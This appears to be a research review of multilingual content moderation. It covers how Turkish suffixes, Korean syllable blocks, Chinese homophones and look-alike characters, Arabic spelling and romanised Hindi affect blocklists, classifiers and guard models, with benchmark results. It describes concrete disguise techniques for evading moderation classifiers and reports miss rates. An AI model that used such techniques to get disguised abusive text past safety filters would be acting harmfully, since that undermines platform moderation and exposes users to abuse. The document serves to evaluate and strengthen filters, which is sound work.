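Oflazer's 1994 program corrects the root and the suffixes together. It finds roots that resemble the start of the misspelled word and adds suffixes one at a time in orders that Turkish allows. It drops a candidate as soon as the candidate differs too much from the typed word. For the misspelling "çaışmalarıyla", it finds both "çalışmalarıyla" (with their work) and "çatışmalarıyla" (with their clashes), each one letter away.

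The program's candidates included the intended word for 95% of 141 misspelled words. It produced an average of 3.6 candidates per word when it allowed one edit and 52 when it allowed two. In a larger test of the ranking, it put the intended word first for 76% of words with one error, 28% of words with two, and 5.5% of words with three or four.

These were typing mistakes, but someone trying to get past a filter can change two letters instead of one, and long Turkish words leave plenty of room for that. A filter that blocks a message if any of the 52 candidates is on its list will flag many innocent misspellings, while one that checks only the top candidate will usually check the wrong word. *Mukayese* (2022) presents a more accurate spelling dictionary, built from a list of four million Turkish words, but the dictionary corrects each word without using the rest of the sentence. A language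 model can use the sentence to choose between "work" and "clashes".

### What happens to word pieces

Classifiers that split words into pieces don't need a dictionary of roots. If the tokeniser keeps "lar" and "dan" whole, the model can reuse what it has learned about them in thousands of words. But most tokenisers choose their pieces by frequency and may cut through the middle of a suffix. Several teams have built tokenisers that follow grammar instead. *VerChol* (2026) reduces the average Tamil word from 3.52 pieces to 1.86. Altinok (2026) notes in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* that preserving suffixes has brought modest but consistent gains on some general language tasks.

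To measure how much the choice of tokeniser matters, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (*TokSuite*, 2025) trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers. They tested the models on simple questions in English, Turkish, Italian, Farsi and Chinese. Native speakers altered the questions in ways that occur in real text.

Noise such as typos, missing spaces and look-alike characters reduced the models' accuracy by 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. Changes in grammatical form reduced it by only 4% on average outside English, so suffixes alone had little effect. Typing on the wrong keyboard or in Latin letters lowered accuracy by 31%.

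One of the team's examples shows why noise does more harm. "Gün sayısı" means "number of days". When someone types the space one letter too late ("güns ayısı"), one common tokeniser splits the phrase into "gün", "s", "ay" (moon) and "ısı" (heat), so the model receives pieces of unrelated words. A model that reads individual bytes (the numbers in which computers store text) avoids this kind of split, but it still lost 18% of its accuracy to noise outside English. The test used 40 general-knowledge questions, so it is better evidence of how well models read damaged Turkish than of how well they moderate it.

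### Korean syllable blocks

Korean also attaches endings to nouns and verbs. 책 (book) becomes 책을 as the object of a verb, and 책에서 means "in the book". A filter that searches for 책 anywhere in the text also matches 책상 (desk), 책임 (responsibility) and 정책 (policy). Limiting the search to the start of a word is less reliable than in English because Korean spacing is flexible.

The Korean alphabet, Hangeul, groups letters into square blocks, one for each syllable. A block has an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. There are 19 initial consonants, 21 vowels and 27 final consonants, plus the option of no final consonant, which gives 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 possible modern blocks. Unicode has a separate number for each.

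In Korean, a small change inside a syllable block produces a different character. The verb 가다 (to go) becomes 간다, 갑니다 or 갈 in different sentences, because part of the ending joins the first block. A filter that looks for 가 misses all three. If it splits the blocks into letters before matching, it can find these forms by looking for ㄱ followed by ㅏ, but it will also match unrelated words such as 강 (river) and 감 (persimmon).

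Splitting the blocks into letters also helps a filter catch disguised words. If someone writes 한국 (Korea) as 헌쿡, both blocks change, but four of the six letters inside them stay the same. A filter that allows a few edits can therefore recognise the word if it compares letters rather than blocks.

### Five families of disguise

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* introduces KOTOX, a dataset of disguised Korean. Researchers at Yonsei University collected disguised texts from sites such as Agoda, Booking.com and Google Maps, and sorted the disguises into five families. The last column of the table gives the share of texts that HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on Reddit posts, misclassified after they also trained it on KOTOX.

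| Family | Plain text | Disguised text | What changes | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonological | 한국인 여러분 (fellow Koreans) | 헌쿡인 열어분 | Letters with a similar sound replace others | 27% |
| Iconological | 멍멍이 귀엽다 (the doggy is cute) | 댕댕이 커엽다 | Blocks that look alike replace others | 29% |
| Transliteration | 공부 망했어요 (my studying went badly) | Gongbu mang했어요 | Latin letters spell out Korean sounds | 29% |
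| Syntactic | 오랜만에 외국여행 (a trip abroad after a long time) | 오만랜에 외여국행 | Blocks swap places; spaces may move too | 35% |
| Pragmatic | 돈 쓰는 호갱 (a gullible customer who spends money) | 돈 °♡ 쓰는 《호갱》≥ㅅ≤ | Hearts, brackets and emoticons appear | 36% |

Korean readers can see through some of these disguises with almost no effort. For example, 여러 and 열어 sound the same because a final consonant carries over to the vowel that follows it. The added symbols are also easy to ignore, and a filter could delete most of them before classifying the text, yet HateBERT made the most errors on that family of disguises. The percentages are only a rough guide to which disguise is hardest, because each text in KOTOX combines two to four families.

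When three native speakers tried to restore 500 disguised sentences to their original wording, they scored 82 out of 100 on a measure of how many short character sequences match the original. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, scored 53 when given five examples. These disguises therefore suit a Korean writer who wants to evade a filter and still be understood by a Korean audience. One of KOTOX's examples disguises the words "only Koreans can make this out", which suggests that some reviewers were hiding from foreign hosts or translation software, not from moderators.

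### What training on disguises achieved

The dataset started with 7,555 pairs of Korean sentences, each with a toxic and a neutral version. Experts in Korean checked the pairs and kept 2,294. A program then made three disguised versions of each pair, about 6,900 in total. The team trained a multilingual classifier on plain sentences, disguised ones or both, and measured F1 on plain and disguised test sentences.

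| Korean training data | F1 on plain text | F1 on disguised text |
|---|---|---|
| None from the team | 79.28 | 56.80 |
| Plain sentences | 95.06 | 53.66 |
| Disguised sentences | 96.30 | 89.57 |
| Both | 96.16 | 88.13 |

Half of the test sentences are toxic, so random guessing would score about 50. The classifier trained on plain Korean was almost perfect on plain text, but its score fell close to chance on disguised text. Another classifier's score fell less, from 91.86 to 69.98, so the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the disguise.

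Training on disguised sentences raised the multilingual classifier's F1 on disguised text by about 36 points. It didn't reduce performance on plain text, although adversarial training did in the English study by Kurita and colleagues. This may be because the disguised training set has three versions of every sentence, so the classifier also had more examples to learn from.

The same rules produced the disguises in the training and test sentences, so the score of 89.57 shows how well the classifier recognizes familiar disguises in new sentences, not how it would handle a sixth family of disguises. Training on four families and measuring F1 on the fifth would test this. In the English tests by Kang and colleagues, training on one disguise often didn't carry over to others.

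The team also collected 144 disguised reviews written by real people. Language models restored these better after training on KOTOX. The score of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model, rose from 11 to 22, and that of EXAONE 3.5, a Korean one, from 6 to 29. So the rules do resemble how people disguise text, though the reviews came from the same kinds of site as the rules. The scores are also far below native speakers' scores on KOTOX, and they measure restoring the text, not judging whether it is abusive.

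### Is it the grammar or the lack of data?

If filters do worse in agglutinative languages, the cause could be the suffixes or a shortage of training text. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) compared hate speech classifiers by training the same language model separately on data in 14 languages. Their results give little support to the idea that suffixes are the main obstacle.

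| Language | Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 96 |
| Turkish | 9,010 | 90 |
| Spanish | 9,000 | 90 |
| German | 9,008 | 90 |
| Hindi | 4,171 | 85 |
| Bengali | 9,007 | 79 |
| Chinese | 4,950 | 75 |
| Korean | 3,065 | 75 |

With about the same number of examples, Turkish did as well as Spanish and German. Korean did much worse, but so did Chinese, which has very few suffixes. The number of examples doesn't fully explain the scores either, since Bengali scored lower than Hindi with more than twice as many. The datasets also differ in their source platforms, topics and labelling practices, so some are probably harder than others.

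Adding examples from other languages didn't make up for the shortage of Korean examples. When Bokaei and colleagues trained one model on all 14 languages together, the Turkish score rose from 90 to 92, but the Korean score fell from 75 to 71.

Some difficulties in moderating Turkish are unrelated to its suffixes and also occur in English. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a hate speech collection in which hateful posts often contain no insult or profanity, while curse words frequently appear in harmless posts. *SarcasTraps* (2026) tests models on sarcastic Turkish hate speech.

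Linguists have studied the question more directly by measuring how well language models predict ordinary text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) examined 1,989 small models in 252 languages. Models for agglutinative languages did worse than models for fusional languages such as Spanish, in which a single ending often combines several pieces of information. The difference remained even when the training data contained the same number of word pieces.

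They then tested whether the cause was tokenisers cutting agglutinative words in the wrong places. In a sample of 22 languages, tokenisers cut at the boundary between stem and suffix more often in agglutinative languages (66%) than in fusional ones (53%). Agglutinative texts needed 3.5% more pieces, but this had no clear relationship with perplexity.

The remaining possible explanation was how developers measure data. Because scripts and word lengths differ, the same content takes up more bytes in some languages than in others, so a language may get much less content than another from the same number of bytes. In a newer set of models, whose developers had adjusted for this, average perplexity was 144 for agglutinative languages and 133 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Arnett and Bergen concluded that differences in the amount of data explain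 the gap, and that no language is harder for a model because of its grammar.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) dispute this in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. The newer models also had different tokenisers and covered different languages, so the adjustment for bytes may not explain why the gap shrank. A difference may also be real even if it isn't statistically significant. Based on the reported statistics, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one of every 13 repeats if grammar made no difference. A proper test would train two models on the same language with the same tokeniser and adjust the amount of data for only one.

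Poelman and colleagues also object to checking only where the stem ends. "Arabaları" (the cars, as an object) consists of "araba", "lar" and "ı", but a tokeniser that splits it into "araba" and "ları" is scored as fully correct. In Finnish, a tokeniser they tested found 37% of the boundaries between stem and suffix and only 20% of those between suffixes. They suggest that agglutinative languages might instead be harder because more pieces can plausibly come next. Within words, each piece had on average about two different neighbours in English, four in German and seven in Finnish. They haven't yet shown that this raises perplexity.

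The objections leave Arnett and Bergen's conclusion unproven, but they don't establish that grammar is the cause either. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) review the wider research in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and take a position in between. They describe morphology as an "interaction effect", meaning the same language can look hard with one tokeniser and amount of data, and much easier with another.

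The dispute makes no difference for a blocklist, because a list can't learn from more data that "kitabı" is a form of "kitap". For trained classifiers, KOTOX offers evidence missing from the perplexity studies. Korean grammar was the same throughout its results, yet F1 on disguised text rose from 54 to 90 when the team changed the training data. Much of the classifier's weakness on those disguises must have come from a lack of disguised examples.

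## What changes in scripts other than Latin?

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, unlike Turkish and Korean, so a filter can match whole words only after it has split the text into words. The phrase 发展中国家 (developing countries) consists of 发展 (develop), 中 (in the middle of) and 国家 (country), but its third and fourth characters also spell 中国 (China). A filter that searches for 中国 anywhere in the text therefore also flags every use of 发展中国家.

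A segmenter, a program that splits Chinese text into words, prevents most of these errors in ordinary writing. But it has to recognise the words, and a disguised word usually isn't in its dictionary, so it may cut that word in two or join half of it to a neighbouring word. A Turkish analyser has a similar problem with "k1tabı", in which it finds no root.

### Thousands of characters, a few hundred syllables

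Nearly every Chinese character stands for one syllable. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (Ji, Hu and Hu, 2026) explains that a Mandarin syllable has an optional opening consonant, a final (the rest of the syllable) and a tone (its pitch pattern). Changing only the tone gives a different word, so bāi means "break apart", bái "white", bǎi "put" and bài "bow".

Mandarin has about 400 syllables, or about 1,300 counting tones. Ignoring tone, the 3,500 most common characters average about nine per syllable, so a two-character word has around 9 × 9 = 81 spellings that sound the same apart from tone. These spellings all use ordinary characters, so Unicode normalisation leaves them unchanged.

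*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) sorts sound-based disguises by what replaces the original characters. Its dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, contains 500 real comments from the Chinese social network RedNote, half of them offensive. The examples in the table are harmless ones from the paper, and the last column gives the F1 score of Qwen2.5-72B, an open Chinese model.

| Replacement | Example | Literal reading | Intended meaning | Comments | F1 |
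|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other characters | 我不李姐 | I not Miss Li | I don't understand | 352 | 0.57 |
| Latin letters | 人见人eye | Everyone who sees, eye | Everyone loves (the child) | 87 | 0.89 |
| Digits | 88 | Eighty-eight | Bye-bye | 32 | 0.74 |
| A mixture | 1个鸡会 | One chicken meeting | A chance | 29 | 0.88 |

Swapping one Chinese character for another was by far the most common disguise and the hardest to detect. A Latin letter or a digit stands out in a Chinese sentence, but a character swap can produce an ordinary phrase such as "Miss Li". The scores for digits and mixtures are rough because each is based on about 30 comments.

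### What the models missed on RedNote

Three native speakers labelled the comments. The harmless half also contains sound-based substitutions, mostly wordplay and typing mistakes, so a model can't do well by flagging every odd spelling. The table shows how many comments in each half the models got wrong.

| Model | Offensive comments missed (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
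| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 157 | 6 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o, with phonetic transcription | 125 | 9 | 0.651 |
| QwQ-32B | 107 | 34 | 0.670 |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 | 0.672 |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest F1 of all the models, with a recall of 0.544. GPT-4o was almost always right when it flagged a comment (precision 0.948), but its recall was only 0.436. Some of the difference between the models comes from how readily they flag comments. QwQ-32B, a Chinese reasoning model, caught seven more offensive comments than o3-mini but also flagged 15 more harmless ones, so their F1 scores were almost equal.

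Newer models have since replaced all of these. The miss rates also don't apply to ordinary abuse, because the team collected comments that were still publicly visible, after RedNote's own moderation had removed others.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the F1 of all five models that don't normally reason before answering. One offensive comment, disguised with sound-alikes, reads literally as "This building is sheltered from the wind." GPT-4o called this an ordinary description, said it had found no sound-alikes, and passed the comment. Its reasoning made the wrong verdict look better supported but didn't uncover the hidden sentence. However, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, which are trained to reason, had the two highest F1 scores. The problem therefore seems to be what a model reasons about, and GPT-4o reasoned about the literal meaning.

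### Why writing out the sounds helps

Guo and colleagues improved GPT-4o's score by giving it each comment in both the original characters and pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters. They left out the tone marks. 李姐 (Miss Li) and 理解 (understand) both become "li jie". Converting to pinyin is a form of normalisation that keeps the sound of a word and discards the choice of characters, which is what the writer changed.

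*Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) suggests why GPT-4o needs this help even though it can already identify how the characters sound. The paper tested it on well-known four-character idioms whose characters had been replaced with sound-alikes, leaving meaningless strings. GPT-4o gave the correct pinyin for 99.6% of the strings and named the right idiom from the pinyin 94.6% of the time, but it identified the idiom directly from the altered characters only 61.8% of the time. If the two steps are independent, doing them in sequence should work about 94% of the time (0.996 × 0.946).

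The model thus had the information it needed but often didn't use it until the pinyin was written out. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered 97.7% of the idioms directly, and its written reasoning often converted the characters to pinyin first. That fits the RedNote results, in which models trained to reason did well but a general request to think step by step made performance worse.

Different words can also share a pinyin spelling. "Li jie" is the toneless spelling of 力竭 (exhausted) too, so a blocklist applied only to the pinyin would flag posts about exhaustion along with its target. Giving the model the original characters as well lets it use the context to tell the meanings apart.

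Many disguises also match the sound of the hidden words only approximately. Writers swap consonants that some speakers pronounce alike, such as "s" and "sh" or "n" and "l". A filter could treat these pairs as identical too, but 四 (four) and 十 (ten) would then become the same syllable. Other writers contract two syllables into one. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of Chinese online reviews, seems to have an example in its title, since "bù hǎo" (not good) said quickly sounds like "bào" (newspaper). The pinyin then has one syllable instead of two, so the model still has to infer the hidden phrase. These reviewers were disguising ordinary criticism, which a service may have no reason to block.

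### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Xiao, Hu and colleagues had already tested pinyin in *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) and concluded that it made every model worse. They used 4,582 sentences, half offensive, and a program that replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence with sound-alikes from a dictionary. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless text. The table shows their results when the models were given instructions in Chinese.

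| Model | Ordinary text | Disguised text | Disguised text with pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.638 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.651 |

Their own figures contradict the conclusion for GPT-4o, which gained 1.4 points from pinyin and also gained a point with English instructions. The three models that lost accuracy were much smaller and may not have been able to use the transcription well. Both studies therefore found that pinyin helps GPT-4o, and their results differ mainly in how much.

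Guo and colleagues reported F1 for offensive comments only. When their results are recalculated as macro-F1, GPT-4o scored about 0.68 on RedNote, and 0.72 with pinyin. The real disguises were therefore somewhat harder than the machine-made ones, and pinyin helped more with them, but the two sets also contain different sentences. People often choose a loose match rather than the predictable swap a dictionary produces.

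Adding pinyin lowered GPT-4o's macro-F1 on ordinary text from 0.796 to 0.763. A service could limit this loss by adding pinyin only for messages that look odd or uncertain, but the sentences that most need it, like the one about the building, look normal.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a blocklist, whose score fell from 0.300 to 0.003. The second figure can't be a true macro-F1, because a list that flagged nothing would score about 0.33 on a collection in which half the texts are offensive. The list still very likely caught little, since the program had replaced the characters the list was searching for.

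### Newer models and other disguises

Models from 2026 handle pronunciation better, but unevenly. Ji and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek V4 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, could pick the true sound-alike of a character from two candidates, where guessing would score 50%. It was right more than 90% of the time when the wrong candidate had a different consonant or final, and 72.7% of the time when only the tone differed. Trouble with tones may not matter much for moderation, because writers who disguise words often change the tone anyway.

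*RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 3,600 artificial messages that pointed readers to a website. The messages combined sound-alikes, look-alikes, split characters and strings of emoji codes. The models recovered the exact web address in 35.2% to 95.2% of messages, depending on the model. The benchmark tests how well models read scam and spam messages, so it doesn't show whether they would recognise abuse. EvoHarmBench, the adaptive test on Chinese posts, covers abuse but doesn't separate sound-based disguises from the rest.

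Evaders can also replace a character with others that look like it. In *SinoGlyphBench*, one method splits 加 (add) into its two parts, 力口. Another replaces the parts with カロ, two Japanese characters that look almost the same. Converting 力口 to pinyin doesn't recover the original, because 力口 reads as "li kou" and 加 as "jia". Two annotators who saw only the altered characters identified the original 99% of the time.

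Of the verdicts that the 12 models got right on the unaltered posts, 75.7% stayed right after the posts were altered. Some wrong verdicts became right, so overall accuracy fell by only five points, which suggests that many verdicts were unreliable even before the changes. The next table shows the share of right verdicts that two models kept on a smaller set of 157 posts, in which every character the method covers was altered.

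| Model | Split characters | Look-alikes from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5, warned about disguises | 85.6% | 76.8% |

Giving the models the text as a picture instead of as characters had mixed effects. On look-alikes from other scripts, they kept an average of 74% of their correct verdicts with pictures, compared with 67% with characters. On split characters, they kept 70% with pictures, compared with 78% with characters. Two of the 12 models can't read images, so the averages cover slightly different groups.

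New slang is a separate problem, because there may be no older word to restore. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) reports that Perspective caught about 6% of 490 unsafe Chinese texts containing recently coined terms. A moderation service from the Chinese company Baidu caught none, but it also caught none of the study's ordinary toxic texts, so its result doesn't show whether slang was harder for it to detect.

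### Arabic spelling

Arabic writers put spaces between words but attach short words such as "and", "with" and "the" to the front of the next one. "And with their book" is a single written word, وبكتابهم. A filter that looks for كتاب (kitāb, "book") only as a whole word or at the start of a word misses it. Searching for كتاب anywhere in a word finds it, but also matches كتابة ("writing"). None of these searches finds the plural, كتب ("books"), because Arabic often forms plurals by changing the inside of a word.

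Arabic writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels, so كتب can mean "books" or "he wrote", and كتاب can mean "book" or "writers". A keyword list can't distinguish these meanings, but a model often can from the rest of the sentence. Adding the marks is also an easy way to disguise a word, because each mark is a separate character and a few are enough to stop the word from matching the list. A filter can safely delete them, since readers manage without them. It can also delete the stroke that stretches a word for decoration, as in كتـــاب.

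Variant letters are harder to handle. Many people type a plain ا instead of أ or إ, and in Egypt they often write a final ي without its dots, as ى. A filter has to treat these letters as equal or it will miss ordinary spellings. But if it treats ى and ي as equal, it can't tell على (on) from the name علي (Ali). Urdu and Arabic also use different characters for "k", so the Urdu کتاب (book) doesn't match the Arabic word even though the two look nearly identical.

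Thai and Burmese writers don't put spaces between most words, so a filter can't rely on spaces to separate them. Amharic has several letters that now sound the same, so ሰላም and ሠላም are both familiar spellings of "selam" (peace). Some Burmese text uses an older encoding called Zawgyi, which stores characters under different numbers from standard Unicode, so a word can look right on screen and still not match a keyword list.

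The 2026 tests of disguised text described above are all in Chinese. They give no miss rates for disguised Arabic, Thai, Amharic or Burmese, so the difficulties in these scripts are predictions based on how people write them. The nearest evidence concerns Urdu, which uses a form of the Arabic script. In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), every model's verdicts were most consistent on Urdu typed in Latin letters, with or without English mixed in. The comparison uses only one collection of each kind, one of which is labelled for emotions instead of harm, and consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

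### Hindi and Arabic in Latin letters

Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters because it is convenient on a phone, and they mix in English as they would in speech. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" (What do I have to do to get this loan?). A blocklist in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, can't match any of it, and an English list can match only "loan", even though the writer isn't trying to evade either list.

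Adding Latin spellings to the list helps only partly, because no standard spelling exists. The Hindi word for "book", किताब, can appear as "kitab", "kitaab" or "ktab". Some Hindi words written in Latin letters also look like English words, such as "main" ("I") and "pair" ("foot"), so a list entry for a Hindi word can flag harmless English.

Romanised Arabic normally uses digits inside words, which would suggest evasion in English. The digits stand for sounds that Latin letters lack, such as 7 for a strong "h" and 3 for a consonant made deep in the throat. A filter that reads 7 as "t", a basic defence against English disguises, therefore turns "mar7aba" ("hello") into "martaba" ("rank").

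A service can instead convert romanised text back to its native script before filtering. *LipiMix* (2026), a study of Nepali mixed with English, notes that most Nepali language tools, including those that detect hate speech, are designed for Devanagari. Rule-based converters handle formal romanisation but perform poorly on casual mixed text. In the loan question, a converter has to change "liye" but not "loan", so it must first identify each word's language.

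Language models skip this step, but they are less accurate on romanised text than on English. Das and colleagues tested 19 models on Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil written in Latin letters and mixed with varying amounts of English. Claude Opus 4.6's average accuracy over seven tasks fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% on the most heavily mixed text. Most models scored below 50% on detecting toxicity.

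That last result should be treated with caution. With two labels, guessing should score about 50%, so refusals or badly formatted answers may explain part of it. A program generated the mixed text. Three models also have identical rows of results, which looks like a mistake.

Scores from existing classifiers are also less reliable on mixed text. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) describes a system for Hindi–English posts that learns when to rely on an English toxicity score, a score for abuse in Indian languages and a set of rules. The researchers trained it on one collection and tested it on another. Among the tenth of posts it rated most likely to be abusive, 88.3% were, a modest gain over the 84.6% for a model without those signals. This result and those of Das and colleagues measure the difficulty of ordinary mixed writing.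 They don't isolate the effect of deliberate disguise, such as the respelling an evader can add.

### When mixed alphabets are normal

A Cyrillic "і" inside the English word "kіtten" is suspicious because an English keyboard doesn't produce it by accident. It is tempting to block every message that mixes alphabets, and on an English forum this might work quite well. Suppose 20 of its messages mix alphabets and 15 of those are disguises. Blocking all 20 gives a precision of 75%. On a forum where people write both Hindi and English, 30,000 messages might mix scripts, with the same 15 disguises among them. Precision is then 0.05%, and the rule blocks 29,985 harmless messages. (All these numbers are invented.)

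Checking for mixed scripts only within single words would avoid flagging most of these people, but not all. The usual Chinese word for karaoke is 卡拉OK, and Japanese writers routinely combine three scripts. A better sign of disguise is a letter that could pass for one from the surrounding script, as the Cyrillic "і" can in a Latin word. The "OK" in 卡拉OK would not count, because it doesn't look like Chinese characters.

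Even this narrower test flags innocent people. The Russian word "с" (with) is a single letter on the same key as the Latin "c", so someone who forgets to switch keyboards types the wrong character, and it looks right on screen. Automatically restoring look-alikes can also corrupt innocent text. カロ may be a disguised 加 in a Chinese post, but in Japanese it is the start of カロリー (calorie).

*SinoGlyphBench* warns against treating mixed scripts or unusual characters as harmful in themselves. Language models can penalise such writing even without a rule against it. Altering the characters in benign posts raised the models' false-positive rate by 5.6 percentage points.

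## How do the three approaches compare on the same test in eleven languages?

Sabadin and colleagues gave the same texts to a blocklist, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, in English and ten other languages. The experiment measures how well a system separates hate expressed in everyday words from harmless text that resembles hate. It doesn't measure how well a system handles disguised text, so one could do well on it and still miss an altered spelling such as "k1tten".

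The texts come from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, but the team left out the suites' disguised spellings. Röttger and colleagues tested their own classifier on those spellings in 2022. In Arabic, it caught 61% of the hateful cases typed in Latin letters and digits, 66% of those with spaces between the letters, and 83% to 86% of those with repeated characters, swapped-in Latin characters or alternative spellings. No comparable figures exist for the five newer systems.

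### Hate without hateful words

Each language has about 140 examples of implicit hate. One Polish example contains no offensive words but ranks women's lives below those of insects. Each language also has about 900 harmless texts from the same suites that resemble hateful ones, including harmless swearing and neutral statements such as "I live with two transgender people" (translated from Mandarin). The guard models classified a sample of these harmless texts, about 420 in most languages.

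This selection is difficult for a blocklist because the hateful texts contain no slurs and many of the harmless ones contain words that a list might include. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a blocklist handles ordinary abuse.

The blocklist was HurtLex. Bassignana, Basile and Patti (2018, *Hurtlex*) built it from more than 1,000 Italian words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had collected for a parliamentary committee on hate. They looked up each word's senses in a multilingual dictionary, discarded the unrelated ones by hand, and used software to translate the rest into 53 languages. The manual step matters because some words also have harmless senses. The Italian word for fennel, for example, is also a derogatory term for a gay man and the name of a Rome metro station. Sabadin's team used the stricter version, which keeps only the senses that annotators judged offensive.

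Even so, the translated lists contain many errors. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that a native speaker accepted only 2,231 of the 3,015 Czech entries (74%) as correct words. The strict English list includes "people" and the Spanish list includes its equivalent, "gente", so Sabadin's team removed very common words before the test.

The toxicity classifier was an open model based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model related to BERT. Its training data covered eight of the eleven languages, and the team used the classifier's default threshold of 0.5. The guard models were PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. For Qwen3Guard, only an "Unsafe" verdict counted as a flag. If "Controversial" had counted too, the smaller version would have flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless texts in ten of the languages.

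### Both kinds of error

The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless texts flagged, and the second is the percentage of implicit hate missed.

| System | English | German | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex blocklist | 52.7 / 60.7 | 30.6 / 83.4 | 4.3 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3 / 15.0 | 49.9 / 33.1 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 22.7 / 72.1 |
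| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2 / 8.6 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 65.4 / 5.5 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The larger Qwen3Guard had the best balance in English and German, though it still flagged more than a quarter of the harmless texts. PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate in English but flagged most of the harmless texts.

The English blocklist flagged 52.7% of harmless texts and only 39.3% of hateful ones, making it less accurate than random guessing. It caught hateful texts mainly by matching words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false alarms.

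When the team put the very common words back into the English list, its balanced accuracy slipped from 0.43 to 0.42. The longer list missed 45.7% of implicit hate instead of 60.7%, but it flagged 70.2% of the harmless texts, 17.5 points more than before.

### Can the systems tell the texts apart?

A filter can miss hate because its threshold is too high or because it gives hateful and harmless texts similar scores. AUC distinguishes these two causes because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The table shows AUC for the classifier and the guard models, and balanced accuracy for the blocklist and for the native speakers who labelled the texts when the suites were built.

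| | English | German | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex blocklist | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native annotators | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The blocklist and the classifier performed close to chance in all eleven languages. In English, PolyGuard ranked the texts slightly better than the larger Qwen3Guard, even though it flagged more than twice as many harmless ones. Much of this over-flagging comes from a threshold that is too low for this task.

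In romanised Hindi, PolyGuard flagged 60% of the hateful texts and 57% of the harmless ones, and no change of threshold would fix this. The two larger guard models each averaged an AUC of 0.81 in the nine languages other than Arabic and romanised Hindi, compared with 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard. In Arabic, the larger models reached only 0.59 and the small one 0.55, and in romanised Hindi all three scored 0.54. Using a larger model would therefore raise the average but widen the gap between languages.

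Native annotators separated the texts well in both languages, so unreadable cases aren't the problem. PolyGuard's training data also included Arabic and Hindi. The Arabic cases are in Egyptian Arabic, which may be less common in training data than the standard written form, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of dialect.

Of the 55 system-language combinations, 51 did reliably worse than the annotators. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless texts hateful. Sabadin's team considers the French cases contested, whereas Röttger and colleagues attributed most disagreements in the suites to annotators who hadn't followed the guidelines. Either way, matching the French annotators is a modest achievement. The English annotators are unusually hard to match because the English suite kept only cases where most annotators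 had agreed with the intended label.

### Zero false alarms in romanised Hindi

The HurtLex blocklist flagged none of the Hindi test cases, hateful or harmless, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and the test cases are in Latin letters. A service that looked only at false positives would conclude that the blocklist treats Hindi speakers perfectly.

In romanised Hindi, all three guard models had their highest miss rate and also their lowest false positive rate. A low false positive rate is useful only if the filter also catches harmful text. The classifier missed only 18.6% of the hateful texts in romanised Hindi, which Sabadin's team takes as proof that a model can handle the language in that form. But it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless texts, so its miss rate was low largely because it flagged most of the texts it received. Its AUC of 0.64 was still the highest of the five systems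 in romanised Hindi.

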